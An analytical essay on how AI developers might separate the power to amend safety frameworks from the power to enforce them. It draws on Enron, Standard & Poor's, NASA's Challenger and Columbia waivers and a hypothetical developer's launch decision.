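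There were warnings besides value at risk. The office breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In February another measure projected a possible yearly loss of $6.3 billion, very close to the final total, but an official responsible for risk in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The risk staff could see and report the breaches, but apparently nobody with the power to make the traders cut their positions felt obliged to use that power.

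Separating control of a limit from the people it binds therefore achieves little if those people can influence how the company measures compliance with it. Norholm could keep its sentence about novices unchanged and hire weaker testers, and it would still be literally true that they "tried and failed". In 2024, for practical reasons, Anthropic's directors gave up their power to approve evaluations in advance, which would help guard against this kind of change. A simple precaution is to run the old and new tests side by side on the same model, and to require fresh approval of the threshold if the results differ.

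### Enron's board gives its finance chief permission

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the energy company Enron, wanted to run investment partnerships that would do business with Enron. Whenever Enron sold something to a partnership, he would have a duty to seek a high price for Enron's shareholders and a low one for his own investors. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from holding an interest in such a business unless the chairman and chief executive found that it would not harm the company. Kenneth Lay, who held both posts, supported the plan. The board approved Fastow's role in the first partnership, LJM1, in June 1999, and gave further approvals that October and in 2000.

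On paper, the directors granted this exception carefully. Fastow could not waive the rule for himself. The directors knew about the conflict beforehand, and they required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to approve each deal and board committees to review the deals once a year.

William Powers, a law school dean who joined Enron's board in October 2001, led the board's inquiry into the company's dealings with the partnerships. The *Report of the Special Investigation Committee* (Powers, 2002) concluded that the controls on those dealings were inadequate and that the people responsible for them had carried them out poorly. Some of the employees who negotiated with the partnerships on Enron's behalf worked under Fastow. The chief accounting officer saw his job mainly as making sure the right people had signed, rather than checking whether Enron was getting a fair price.

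Fastow earned at least $30 million from the partnerships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The directors did not learn how much he had made until the scandal broke in October 2001. Enron also used deals with the partnerships to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its reported results over about a year. It went bankrupt in December 2001. A U.S. Senate report on the board's role described the first approval under the heading "With Few Questions Asked".

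Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits this case closely. The directors had the right to refuse, but they relied on Fastow and his colleagues to describe what they were approving. They also relaxed because there were conditions, although how well a condition works depends on who enforces it. If Norholm's board waived its rule for ninety days on condition of "closer monitoring", it would need to know who was monitoring Heron, whom that person reported to, and what result would end the waiver.

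A rule can also fail without anyone approving an exception, as happened with an older partnership, Chewco. Michael Kopper, one of Fastow's subordinates, managed Chewco and profited from it, and Powers found no evidence that Lay or the board had agreed to this. A company that examines only how its board handled requests for exceptions would miss a case like Kopper's.

The inquiry also had a conflict of interest of its own, because one of its three members had chaired the board's finance committee while Enron was doing these deals. The parts of the report that judge the board and its committees therefore give only the views of Powers and the other member. This let the inquiry use the third member's knowledge of the history, which it needed, without having him judge his own conduct.

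### Making companies disclose their waivers

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 406 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules that implement it require a public company to tell investors whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and senior financial officers. If the company amends the relevant parts of the code or grants one of those officers a waiver, it must normally announce this within four business days, either on its website or under Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events. For a waiver, it must give the officer's name, the date and the nature of the waiver.

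The SEC foresaw that companies might avoid granting anything they would have to call a waiver, so it included the "implicit waiver", which prevents managers from keeping a known breach private by never discussing it. The SEC defines this as a company's "failure to take action within a reasonable period of time" over a material departure from the code that an executive officer knows about.

If a similar rule covered Norholm's framework, it would apply if the chief executive read that testers had got two of nine steps out of Heron and launched it anyway without approving anything in writing. After a reasonable time, his silence would count as a waiver, and Norholm would have to tell the public. California's SB 53 has no comparable rule, because its duty to publish changes covers new wording but not one-off departures from the existing text. Engineering organisations such as NASA also grant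 formal waivers of safety requirements, and these at least leave a written record that someone can examine later.

Item 5.05 requires a company to disclose a waiver but leaves it free to grant one. It also depends on somebody accepting that a departure took place. If Norholm's head of safety rules that two steps were never "that help", then on her reading there was no departure and Norholm has nothing to disclose.

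A company can also write exceptions into the rule itself. Enron's code allowed an employee to hold an outside interest if the chairman and chief executive consented, so one could argue that Fastow's role complied with the code. On that view, the disclosure rule that Congress passed largely because of Enron might not have applied in Enron's case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly lets the chief executive accept a risk that the SAG considers too high. A disclosure rule for AI frameworks would therefore have to cover the use of such exceptions as well as departures from the text.

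If Anthropic completes its share sale, these rules will apply to it, and it will have to report within days any waiver of its code of ethics for its chief executive. Item 5.05 would not cover a departure from the Responsible Scaling Policy unless the company had made that policy part of the code.

### Standard & Poor's publishes one method and uses another

Standard & Poor's rates the safety of bonds, and the companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings. In 2011 it was rating bonds backed by bundles of commercial mortgages. According to SEC orders from January 2015, it told investors that it was using one calculation when it was using a looser one.

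The calculation concerned the debt service coverage ratio, which compares a building's income with its yearly loan payments. In an example with invented figures, an office block earns $9 million a year after costs and carries a $100 million loan. The owner pays a rate of 5.5%, but Standard & Poor's published method calculated the yearly payments at a fixed, cautious rate, here 8.5%, in case the owner had to refinance on worse terms.

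> published method: 9 ÷ (100 × 8.5%) = 1.06
>
> method in use: 9 ÷ (100 × 7%) = 1.29

The 7% is the average of the cautious rate and the actual one. The second method makes the building seem to have a comfortable margin, so the issuer needs a smaller cushion to protect holders of the top-rated bonds. That made Standard & Poor's ratings more attractive to issuers, who could choose another agency if Standard & Poor's was too strict. The SEC found that the group was trying to win back business.

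Standard & Poor's used the looser calculation for six deals and for preliminary ratings on two more. Its reports to investors listed ratios calculated the stricter way, so an investor who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct but still not known how the agency had reached its ratings. In July 2011 the agency withdrew its preliminary ratings on a $1.5 billion deal after finding that it had been calculating the ratio in conflicting ways. It later settled with the SEC for more than $58 million and with New York and Massachusetts for $19 million, and agreed not to rate most new deals of this type for a year.

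The analysts had obtained a looser standard without amending the published one. A separate SEC order described a similar practice in the agency's monitoring of older bonds backed by home loans. Between 2012 and 2014, staff changed an important assumption in a way that conflicted with the published criteria. Instead of following the agency's procedure for changing those criteria, they used improvised workarounds that the agency did not fully disclose.

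By 2011, the SEC had already tried to keep commercial pressure away from rating methods by barring the people who negotiate fees from determining ratings or approving methods. In 2014 it adopted a wider rule that barred anyone who takes part in sales or marketing, or is influenced by sales considerations, from helping to set a rating or a method. Covering influence is sensible, because an analyst can know that her group is losing customers without hearing it from sales staff. But influence is much harder to prove than attendance at a sales meeting. Even if Norholm kept its sales staff out of every discussion of Heron, the head of safety would still know the launch date.

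Congress also separated amendment from enforcement. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a rating agency's board has to approve the agency's rating methods. The compliance officer may not rate bonds, sell anything or help develop the methods, and her pay may not depend on the agency's financial results, though small agencies can get exemptions. The limits on developing methods and on pay are stricter than those of the Basel Committee, which lets compliance staff propose amendments and receive pay tied to the whole bank's results.

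Under this stricter arrangement, a compliance officer who notices that a method is failing can report it but cannot help fix it, and the people who do fix it may understand the problem less well. This arrangement probably suits rating agencies because their methods are technical products with their own specialists. An AI developer with a small safety staff might struggle to find two groups who understand a threshold for biological weapons well enough for one to write it and the other to judge models against it.

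The prohibition alone would not have prevented what happened in 2011 either. The compliance officer had to notice that the analysts' calculation differed from the published one, which a signature on each rating would not have revealed. Noticing the difference takes access to working files and the skill to redo the sums.

### Schuett's three lines for AI developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) that AI developers adopt the three lines model. Research and product teams would form the first line, teams that specialise in risk, compliance or ethics the second, and internal auditors who report to the board the third. He argued that this could reveal risks for which no team was responsible, make existing precautions work better and help directors check what managers told them. He acknowledged that there was little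 good evidence on how far the model reduces risk in practice. JPMorgan had risk staff and internal auditors in 2012, when it lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett proposes that internal auditors assess whether a developer's risk management is adequate and effective, and report to the board. Employees could also bring concerns to them, which would be valuable if tips uncover as many problems at AI developers as they do in fraud cases. He presents internal audit as a way to supplement outside reviews of a developer's compliance, not replace them. Internal auditors are there all year and know the company, but they are still its employees.

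The model implies an answer to who should own a safety framework, though neither paper is mainly about that question. The board sets how much risk the company will accept. Managers own the policy that puts this into practice, and their specialists draft and monitor it. Internal auditors own none of it, since they would lose their independence if they wrote a threshold or approved an AI model. Under this arrangement, Norholm's head of safety could keep drafting amendments and judging compliance, provided the board approved her drafts and an auditor who reported to neither her nor the chief executive could examine her rulings.

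Such an auditor could have caught some of what went wrong in the three cases. An auditor at Norholm could compare the test staff ran with the one the board had in mind when it approved the threshold, recalculate a result from the working files, and check whether the rulings on what "that help" means had drifted. Anthropic's yearly review of procedure would not cover most of this. But an auditor can examine a ruling only if someone wrote it down, and Anthropic's policy does not require that.

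Schuett's proposals help less with a failure like Enron's, where the board itself had agreed to the arrangement. An internal auditor reports her findings to the directors but cannot stop a launch. If Norholm's directors want Heron on sale as much as the managers do, they can approve the launch even after she tells them exactly how far Heron falls short of the framework.

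## What did NASA learn from managers waiving their own safety constraints?

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after a manager repeatedly waived a safety constraint he had imposed himself. Investigators of the 2003 loss of Columbia concluded that the people running the shuttle programme should not control its technical requirements or the waivers to them. NASA then gave part of that control to engineers outside its programmes, a stronger remedy than an internal auditor. But it soon redesigned the arrangement, and in one later group of programmes it let programme management and technical control merge again.

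### Six waivers before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to reach the rings. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, traced how they responded when it did.

| Flight | What engineers found or predicted | What managers concluded |
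|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nothing reported at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Damage at two joints; at worst 0.090 inches predicted, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing | Not a constraint on future launches |
| January 1985 | In the coldest launch so far, gas got past first rings and heat reached a second one | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
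| April 1985 | 0.171 inches gone from a first ring that had never sealed, and damage to the second ring | A launch constraint, waived for six flights in a row |

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed the constraint in July 1985. He then waived it for every flight from late July to 12 January 1986. Challenger launched on 28 January and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

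Mulloy had the authority to do this. He told the commission that he had "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' readiness, and according to a note on Marshall's record of the problem, the project manager could lift the constraint.

He also applied a looser test than the written one. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, a problem this serious remained a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had good reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. Mulloy told the commission about reviews that let the shuttle fly even though the damage might well recur, as long as it stayed within what tests and earlier flights had shown the rings could survive. Managers tolerated more damage as the damage got worse. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", because managers treated each safe flight as a reason to accept the same risk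 again.

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, knew about the constraint or the six waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the concern, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the readiness papers for Challenger's last flight. Headquarters did know about the O-ring damage, because Marshall and Thiokol had briefed officials there in August 1985. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next launch.

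Challenger's own flight had no recorded waiver. In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had been open for a long time, and a Thiokol engineer drafted a request to close this one, although the repair was unfinished. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. As a result, there was no open constraint to discuss at the final reviews.

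The waivers did not directly cause the accident. NASA had imposed the constraint because of damage at the joint between a booster and its nozzle, but Challenger failed at a joint between two booster segments, for which Marshall's tracking report listed no constraint. The cold also mattered. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the company's managers reversed that advice after NASA officials challenged it. Still, enforcing the constraint would have grounded the shuttle, and managers had excused the damage at both kinds of joint in much the same way.

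An earlier waiver shows the limits of sending such decisions to someone more senior. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, so the joint no longer met a basic requirement of the shuttle programme. Headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Two officials told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this. The programme manager at the time, who had also approved it, said he had assumed the backup would work in most cases. The approvers were outside the booster project, but they relied on the project's view of the joint and wanted the shuttle to fly.

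The sociologist Diane Vaughan later examined the most controversial of the apparent rule violations, expecting to find misconduct. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that the managers' actions were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". This is hard to reconcile with Marshall's failure to report the constraint, but she may well be right about the waivers themselves. If so, an auditor who checked only whether Mulloy had followed the waiver procedure would have found little wrong.

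### The Columbia board's remedy

The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on the night before Challenger's launch. It recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, with direct authority across the agency. NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

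Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam onto the orbiter, but the tank had done so for 22 years, and managers had come to see the damage as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. The shuttle programme controlled engineering and safety as well as cost and schedule, and decided for itself how much safety oversight it needed. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, objected that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", in a remark reported by the journalist Graham Warwick.

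The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and "all waivers to them". The authority would also verify launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power would have mattered before Challenger because, according to Aldrich's testimony, the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly and so never sent him the reports required for one.

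NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule. Otherwise, a programme manager who disliked an engineer's refusals could cut the engineer's budget, or an engineer who had to meet the schedule might refuse less often.

The proposed authority would also have combined several powers, setting the requirements, granting exceptions and judging whether the shuttle met them. The board was less concerned with how many powers someone held than with what they stood to gain. Under its plan, Mulloy could still have argued for a waiver, but he would have had to persuade someone who was not responsible for getting the shuttle launched.

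The board took much of this from the US Navy. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to prevent flooding. Its managers cannot adapt a requirement for a particular project unless two other bodies agree, one with final authority over technical requirements and one that verifies compliance. Waivers are rare. The Navy's separate nuclear propulsion programme, whose director serves for at least eight years, records the reason for every technical requirement so that anyone who later wants to change one can check whether the reason still applies.

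By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This record is weaker evidence for separation than it looks, because the board chose three organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common. An organisation that had separated these powers and still failed would not have been in its sample. The Navy programmes also had long training, stable funding and a habit of asking for dissenting opinions, and any of these could explain part of their success.

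### NASA builds the authority, then rebuilds it

NASA at first followed the recommendation fairly closely. It made its chief engineer the Independent Technical Authority, and he gave senior specialists written warrants to decide technical questions in their own fields. NASA also formed an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and analysis, so that people outside a programme did not have to rely entirely on the programme's own account.

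Around 2006 NASA replaced the network of warrant holders with a system that ran through the engineering and safety departments of its field centres. This moved the authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, and also closer to the programmes, because the centres depend on them for much of their work.

The programme management rules that NASA reissued in 2021 keep this basic design. They provide for technical authorities in engineering, safety, and health and medicine, with funding from outside the programme. The programme manager still runs the mission and formally accepts its risks, but needs the relevant technical authority's agreement on significant safety risks. If people could be hurt, those who would face the danger, or their representative, must also consent. A manager who wants an exception to a requirement must ask the organisation that set it.

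If a manager and a technical authority cannot agree, they take the dispute to the next level of both chains of command, and if necessary all the way to NASA's Administrator. Any member of a team can also file a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendations, send the document to the next level, and notify the level above that. Mulloy would have broken this rule by keeping such a dispute inside Marshall. But the technical authority does not have an absolute veto. The manager may tell the next level of both chains and then go ahead while the dispute continues.

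A dispute of this kind reached NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded their opposition to launching, because foam could still come off part of the tank. Griffin overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely that July. As Feynman's point about Russian roulette makes clear, the safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right. But he and the public knew about the objections, and it would have been clear that he was responsible if the flight had gone wrong.

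### Did the reform work?

The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and NASA did not lose another crew. That is too few flights to tell whether the new authority helped. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights would be about two in three even if nothing had improved. Any improvement could also have come from NASA's changes to the tank or from its new inspections of the shuttle for damage in orbit.

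The separation did not last everywhere. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rocket, crew capsule and ground systems that NASA was building for deep space. *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) found that the technical authorities for engineering and safety in the organisation managing all three also held programme jobs in the same fields. They were overseeing work they were partly responsible for, while facing pressure over its cost and schedule. NASA officials believed that the arrangement saved money and made the work more efficient.

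NASA only partly agreed with the criticism. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Warns NASA to Avoid Management Mistakes*, it insisted that the combined roles had been "successfully implemented", but planned to separate them as the work moved from design to integration and testing. It separated the engineering roles in February 2018 and the safety roles in March 2019. GAO had warned that combining the roles could impair the officials' independence, not that the officials had approved anything unsafe. Still, NASA had lost 14 astronauts in two accidents, combined the roles again within 15 years of the second, and separated them only after an outside auditor criticized the arrangement.

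The findings on Boeing's Starliner are less direct evidence. The capsule took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 on a test flight planned to last up to 14 days. Its thrusters malfunctioned, and NASA brought it back empty after 93 days, although Boeing had argued that it was safe for the crew. NASA's investigation, released in February 2026, found hardware failures, gaps in the spacecraft's qualification for flight, and cultural problems, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reported that the investigators also blamed NASA's own leadership and culture. NASA put the flight in the same class of mishap as Challenger and Columbia.

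By then NASA had had technical authorities for almost two decades, so they were evidently not enough to prevent bad leadership or to stop a crew from flying on an inadequately tested spacecraft. These findings do not show that combining the powers to set and waive safety constraints caused the failure, or that NASA would have done as well without separating them. The decision to return the capsule empty suggests that, by that stage at least, people inside the agency could refuse a risk that the manufacturer thought acceptable.

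### How much of this applies to AI thresholds?

NASA's requirements were based on decades of experience with rockets, metals and seals, while AI developers are still working out what their thresholds should measure. Developers therefore have better reason than NASA did to amend their rules often and to involve the people who ran the tests.

The contrast is smaller for the O-rings. The Rogers Commission found that before the accident neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. Engineers were learning about it from flights and tests, and some of what they learned supported a looser limit. In early tests, for example, a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing, and Mulloy later relied on tests in which a ring survived the loss of 0.125 inches. The tests may have been sound, but he was using them to justify flights he was responsible for. A decision to loosen a limit can therefore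 reflect both honest learning and self-serving judgment, even when everyone can see the measurements.

Self-serving changes are probably harder to detect at an AI developer. Investigators could see that the damage in April 1985, 0.171 inches, exceeded the prediction of 0.070 inches. If a developer changes "substantial help" to "complete instructions", outsiders have no comparable figure for how much more danger the new wording allows. NASA also recovered most of its boosters from the sea and could inspect the rings after each flight, whereas Norholm may never find out if somebody nearly succeeds in making a weapon with Heron's help.

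Astronauts can also consent to the danger they face, but nobody at Norholm can consent for the people Heron might endanger.

Amending a rule can also hide a pattern that waivers would reveal. Mulloy left the constraint in place and waived it six times, so the commission could count the waivers once it found the record. If he had rewritten the constraint in July 1985 to allow the damage he expected, the next six flights would have complied with it and no waivers would have been recorded.

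## How could a developer separate amendment from enforcement?

A developer could copy NASA by giving engineers outside the launch team a say over every waiver. It could also change who approves the framework, when a new version takes effect, or who writes the thresholds. Applying six designs to the same hypothetical case shows which routes to an early launch each design leaves open.

### A crossed threshold and a late safeguard

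Norholm has since trained a larger model, Plover, and has added a rule to its framework:

> If novices using a Norholm model complete any step of the laboratory trial at twice the rate of novices using a search engine, Norholm will not release the model until its cross-account monitor is running.

The monitor is software that spots users who spread one dangerous project across several accounts. The launch is due on day 15, but the monitor won't be ready until day 57, six weeks too late.

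The testers report on day 1. On the trial's easiest step, growing a harmless culture, 12 of 20 volunteers using Plover succeeded, compared with 5 of 20 using a search engine. That is 2.4 times the rate, so Plover has crossed the threshold. On the hardest step, 5 volunteers using Plover succeeded, compared with 4 using a search engine, a ratio of 1.25.

The chief executive and the head of safety think they defined the threshold badly. First-year students learn to grow cultures, so help with that step hardly brings anyone closer to a weapon. The two executives want to change "any step" to "the hardest step", and they may be right. But the testers know that with so few volunteers, the true ratio on the hardest step could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 4. Repeating the test with 200 volunteers would narrow that range considerably but take four weeks.

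Amending the rule is one way to launch on time. The head of safety could instead interpret it by ruling that growing a culture is preparation, not a "step". Or the executives could waive the rule for six weeks while staff read samples of conversations by hand.

### The board votes on the executives' draft

Under a policy roughly like Anthropic's, Norholm's executives write their amendment on day 3, and the directors receive it on day 5 and vote on day 12. If the directors approve it, Plover launches on day 15 in full compliance with the framework.

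The directors know what they read in the covering memo. Whoever writes the memo could, in good faith, give the ratio of 1.25 and leave out the range, because they find the 1.25 convincing. A director who has never run a trial may not think to ask about the range, and that question may be the only remaining check on the draft before the directors approve it.

A board can make up for much of its lack of expertise. It can hear from the testers without executives present, require a note with every draft on whether the new wording would change the result for a model awaiting release, and refuse to approve anything it doesn't understand. If Norholm's directors did these things, they would probably ask on day 12 for the larger trial. If the trial supported the executives, Plover could launch on about day 41, more than two weeks before the monitor was ready.

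Giving the board a vote on the text still leaves executives other ways to avoid a rule. If the directors refuse an amendment on day 12, the head of safety can rule on day 13 that growing a culture never counted as a "step". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest a commitment to get board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. This would help because the directors would have to review Plover as well as the draft, and would see a convenient ruling as part of the release decision. They would then share the powers to amend and enforce the framework without running the launch.

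### One officer owns the text and another judges the model

Norholm could appoint a policy officer to draft the framework and a compliance officer to decide whether models meet it. The policy officer would answer to the chief executive, and the compliance officer would answer to the directors who hold no management job. The testers send their results straight to the compliance officer on day 1. On day 2 she finds that Plover has crossed the threshold and that Norholm cannot release it without the monitor.

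Even if amendments need a board vote, executives can still avoid a rule by reinterpreting or waiving it. A separate enforcer prevents this because she decides whether, for example, growing a culture counts as a step, and nobody else can grant a waiver. Her reading has to prevail over the policy officer's, though. Otherwise she would be like the American workplace safety commission that had to accept the rule-writer's interpretation. The arrangement also removes most of the reward for vague drafting, because a policy officer who writes "substantial" cannot know how she will read it.

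But the executives can still change the framework themselves. If the policy officer needs only the chief executive's agreement, they can change "any step" to "the hardest step" on day 4, and on day 5 the compliance officer has to pass Plover under the new wording. She has made the executives act openly, which has some value, but the model still launches on day 15. Norholm would also need a check on amendments, such as a board vote.

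The main worry is that the compliance officer will come to side with the colleagues whose launch she is blocking. She works with them, and she may own shares that will rise if the launch goes ahead. The non-executive directors can hire her, pay her in cash rather than shares and keep the sole power to dismiss her, but that doesn't stop her from wanting her colleagues to like her. The job may also lose its independence over time, as happened when NASA let some of its technical authorities take programme jobs, so the directors would have to check periodically that she still has only one role.

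A shortage of experts matters less for judging than for drafting, because comparing 2.4 with "twice the rate" takes no special knowledge. Recognizing that the testers used weak methods takes some expertise, but she could hire outsiders for that.

### Executives may tighten, but need consent to loosen

Suppose the executives can make the framework stricter whenever they like, but need consent from an outside trust to make it looser. They can add an emergency test in an evening, but their draft about the hardest step has to wait for the trust's consent. The trust has three weeks to decide and answers on day 24, so Plover launches nine days late even if the trust consents.

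Someone has to decide which amendments loosen the framework, since a single amendment can tighten one thing and loosen another, as Anthropic's rewording of its research threshold did in April 2026. Norholm could apply the old and new wording to every model it has tested. The change is a loosening if any model fails the old wording but passes the new, as Plover does. This comparison will miss changes that matter only for abilities no model yet has, so the trust should decide doubtful cases.

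An outside trust may know even less than a board. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often have limited time, information and access to models, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. However, the existing rule stays in force until the trust approves a change, so the trust can withhold approval until it gets the testers' full report.

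A one-way rule can also discourage strict rules, because executives who know they cannot easily undo a precaution will adopt fewer precautions, or will word them so loosely that they never need consent to relax them. Expiry dates help make executives more willing to adopt precautions. Norholm, for example, could adopt its emergency test for 90 days, after which the test would lapse without anybody's consent unless the executives renewed it. The trust also needs someone else to interpret the text independently, to guard against loose wording.

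Anthropic's largest loosening of its policy would have been a hard case for such a trust. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. It removed that language in version 3.0, in February 2026, on the grounds that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund see three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept the promise and relied on an escape clause about competitors, or dropped the promise and explained why. The escape clause would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, although they think it makes the deployment of models with unacceptable risks more likely.

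If an outside trust had refused its consent, Anthropic could still have used the escape clause. The promise would have stayed in the written policy, but the argument would have shifted to what the clause allowed, much as the earlier cost model predicts when a company makes only amendment harder. Anthropic had also widened the clause in the meantime, from an "extreme emergency" in the original policy to any case where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. That change did not alter any threshold, so a rule about loosening the policy would have to cover escape clauses explicitly.

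### New wording applies only to new models

Norholm could let its executives change the framework however they like, provided each change applies only to models whose training has not begun. The executives could then adopt "the hardest step" on day 3 without asking anybody. Plover would stay under the old text, because its training had already begun, and would launch on day 57.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to judge whether the executives are right about cultures. They gain nothing for Plover by changing the rule, and they can't be sure which wording will suit a model that doesn't exist yet. They can make a good guess, since developers forecast what their next models will be able to do, but a forecast is a much poorer guide to convenient wording than a test report.

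If the executives are right, Norholm loses six weeks for no benefit. Mathur reports that Anthropic recently put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and alignment work. Amodei called this delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. So a leading developer can decide that safety work justifies a six-week delay. Norholm may find the delay harder to manage, because a delay imposed two weeks before a launch is more disruptive than a planned one.

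The freeze could also last much longer than six weeks. Developers often make several releases by training the same underlying model further, so a badly written rule might apply to Plover's successors for a year or more. If Norholm counted each release as a new model, its executives could give Plover two more weeks of training and call the result a model whose training began on day 4. The rule therefore has to count from the original large training run, even though this makes the freeze longer.

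If a rule turns out to be silly, an honest waiver is probably the best remedy. If the board approved the waiver and Norholm published it, Plover could be released early and everybody could see that it had not met the rule. Norholm would still need some control over waivers and interpretation. Stricter rules would also need an exemption from the waiting period, which would otherwise delay urgent protections.

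### A public log and an outside check

Keeping a log of interpretations and waivers doesn't prevent a developer from making any of them. On day 3, Norholm's head of safety rules that growing a culture is not a "step" and writes down her reasons. The company publishes the ruling on day 8, critics have a week to object, and Plover launches on day 15. Some months later, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its framework.

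Still, she has to give a reason she would be willing to see published, and she cannot easily rule the other way next year if that would suit her better. The reviewer also gets a dated record, which makes it easy to spot a narrow interpretation that appears two days after a bad test result.

A log fails when people leave things out of it. Norholm could adopt the American securities rule that treats an executive's failure to act on a known departure as a waiver, but somebody would still have to discover the departure. Outside reviewers might do so. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had not reported to senior managers, and people did better work when they expected an audit.

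The same authors set out the choices a company faces when it commissions a review, and group them into three packages.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | An accounting firm and experts in the field |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also how procedures work day to day, monitoring systems and code |
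| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

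The minimalist reviewer would learn that Norholm has a head of safety and a framework. A reviewer with internal reports and interviews could find the ruling on "step" and ask the testers what they thought of it. Only the comprehensive review would establish whether the monitor was running, and on which accounts.

Turning the framework into specific controls also exposes vague drafting. A reviewer can check whether the cross-account monitor was running on all traffic at the time of release. But to check whether safeguards were "sufficient", the reviewer has to ask who decided what was sufficient, and when.

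Even in the comprehensive package, the yearly review begins in month six, too late to delay a launch on day 15. Homewood and colleagues list reviews triggered by a particular event as an option, but none of their packages includes them. If Norholm required a review whenever a model crossed a threshold, the reviewer could arrive on day 2. She could then check one rule for one model in the two weeks before the launch, though probably not much more.

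Reviews cost money and also carry risks. Staff may put less in writing if they expect an outsider to read it, and a wrong verdict can create false confidence. Reviewers can also leak or lose what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed two incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues recommend the usual precautions, such as tracking which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a closed room.

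### How much Anthropic's reviewers can check and publish

The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy covers only procedure. The reviewer can check whether the company published a Risk Report on time, whether the right people approved it and whether the board received its quarterly update on complaints. These checks matter because an officer who skips a signature is probably skipping other things too.

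Checking signatures alone would not have caught a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Its models have had filters to block help with biological weapons since May 2025, but The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on some of the company's traffic, including 133 million chats with contractors. Every signature could have been in order for those eleven months. Catching the failure required tracing real traffic through the system to see whether the filters were running. Only Homewood and colleagues' comprehensive package includes that kind of technical evidence.

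Outside reviews of Risk Reports examine the substance more closely. In its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research with Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR depends on access to Anthropic's data, so its public disagreement with the company is good evidence of independence. But the review appeared more than two months after the report, and the policy does not require Anthropic to delay anything when a reviewer disagrees.

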